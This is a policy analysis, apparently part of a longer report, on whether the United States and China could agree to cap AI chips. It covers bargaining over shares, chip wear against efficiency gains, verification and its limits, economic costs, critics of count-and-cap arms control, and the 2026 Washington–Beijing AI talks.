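Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. A hardware freeze at present levels would do that. Japan left the naval treaties over a limit of 60 per cent of American tonnage, and a freeze would hold China to about 17 per cent of American computing capacity. An equal ceiling would be no easier to agree on, because either the United States would have to give up five of every six chips, or China could expand sixfold while the United States could not expand at all.

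The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. If that is right, China would be more likely to accept a ceiling once it had nearly caught up with the United States, but American policy is meant to keep it from catching up.

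Goldstein and Salib want the United States to threaten to throttle China's supply of AI hardware in order to get a mutual deal. Rhodium Group's estimates suggest that this could work, but only if Beijing believed the threat. Under the policy of renting to China, China would have at least a fifth of the American total by 2030, more than the sixth it would have under a freeze. Under strict controls, it would have a fifth if its factories expanded fast and a seventeenth if they did not. If Chinese leaders cared only about their expected share in 2030, strict controls should make them prefer the freeze unless they were more than about 75 per cent sure of fast expansion. They might well be that sure, or they might refuse a permanent second place whatever the odds. Rhodium Group also doubts that the White House will commit to either policy, and expects an inconsistent mix of the two.

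A ceiling might survive longer if China's share could rise on an agreed schedule, as the coffee treaties allowed export quotas to change. The United States would then have to agree in advance to give up part of its lead.

### What happens when chips wear out

A halt to production would have no end date, but it would become stricter every year, because AI chips usually last only a few years in heavy use. If a share *w* of the chips fails each year and software efficiency grows by a factor *g*, then after *t* years the original stock is worth

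*N* × ((1 − *w*) × *g*)ᵗ

in chips at the starting level of efficiency. The table begins with 100,000 chips and shows the position after five years. The failure rates are invented.

| Chips lost each year | Still working | Worth if efficiency triples each year | Worth if efficiency grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59,000 | 14 million | 220,000 |
| 30% | 17,000 | 4 million | 62,000 |

If software efficiency triples each year, the gains far exceed the losses from failing chips. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year just to keep total capacity level. Capacity falls only in the last case, which combines high losses with slow progress in software. Without the kind of research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose, a production halt would therefore slow AI much less than the falling number of chips suggests.

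The same gains would make the halt easier to bear, since companies could serve more customers with fewer machines. If the restrictions on research worked, those gains would stop, and the owners of failing chips would press for new ones. New START avoided this problem by letting the United States and Russia repair or replace old weapons. A hardware ceiling could also allow one new chip for each one scrapped, but the parties would then argue again about how many old chips a new one is worth.

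### Few factories and large buildings

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, which would help anyone trying to verify a limit on them. According to Belfield, each controlled good with both civilian and nuclear uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. A new chip factory takes years to build, so another country could not quickly replace these firms.

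The chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. If each H100 and its share of cooling and other equipment use 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Ansari (2026) judges in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power data can already be used to find large computing sites, although power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. That weakness matters less for a ceiling than for a ban on training, because a ceiling applies to AI chips whatever they are used for.

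Small groups of chips are much easier to hide. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would together have 1,600 chips, enough in principle to train a model of GPT-4's size in a year, yet each site would look harmless on its own. Slow connections between the sites would make this inefficient, but developers are getting better at distributed training, which Ansari counts among the main threats to hardware controls.

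Chips that recorded their own use would help inspectors. Ansari reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years before enough chips had them. Other countries may learn to make advanced chips during those five and a half to eight years. Until enough chips have meters, inspectors would need regular access to the buildings, which would create the same risks to commercial and military secrets that made Russia and Iraq resist inspection.

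### The cost of leaving chips idle

Limiting chips would sacrifice revenue, whereas a government that dismantles a stored warhead loses only a weapon. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 H100s earn about $1.75 billion a year, more than half of the roughly $3.1 billion they would have cost in 2025. The same chips can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to helping design a weapon or a drug, so a limit tight enough to matter militarily would also hurt hospitals, banks and software companies.

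Investors have planned for rapid growth, and companies with such plans would lobby hard against a ceiling. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, although Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that actual spending has lagged well behind. Some voters would support a ceiling. Rhodium Group describes a growing backlash against data centres around the American midterm elections of November 2026, but protests might only move the data centres to another country.

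Governments might avoid these costs at first by setting the ceiling well above what anyone held, as SALT II did for the United States. Ansari says that the computing used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. If national stocks of chips grew that fast, they would reach a ceiling of ten times the present level in about 20 months.

### The objection to counting and capping

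Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, argue that the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control do not suit AI because it is a general-purpose capability. One model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack "with no inspectable change in inventory". Countries compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg consider none of these suitable for inspections or ceilings. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that makes this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.

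The objection is strong against any rule that tries to separate peaceful AI from military AI by counting chips, but weaker against a limit on total capacity, which does not depend on that distinction. Dodge and Hochberg also want strict export controls on chips, cloud access and the machines that make chips. If smugglers and rental companies can defeat a ceiling, they can defeat those controls too. Export controls do have a clear advantage, because Washington can impose them without China's consent or access to Chinese sites.

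They also argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. This seems to contradict Goldstein and Salib, who expect China to refuse a deal that keeps it behind. Both could be right, since China might welcome limits that slow the United States but reject limits that keep China behind. A treaty would need limits that both countries wanted to keep, and it is hard to see what those would be with a sixfold gap between them.

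A register is therefore more likely to last than a ceiling, because its members would give up some secrecy but no chips. Governments would probably fail to negotiate a ceiling. If they did agree on one, it would most likely end as SALT II did, once keeping to it became a burden. With chips, that could happen within two or three years.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI several times in the autumn of 2026 but left chips out of the talks. Export controls were not on the agenda when Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea at their Washington summit later that week. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence"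 (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Bessent wants to use the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of which incidents either government must report, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

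According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 agreement that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over advanced chips remained unresolved.

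The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* warns against treating the 2024 pledge as a model for harder agreements, because China is far less likely to accept limits on its AI development. It notes that Washington and Moscow agreed on a crisis hotline and the first test ban within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis, after years without results, and that Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare. The AI incident channel resembles that hotline, but the published results of the 2026 summits do not limit how many chips either country may hold. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
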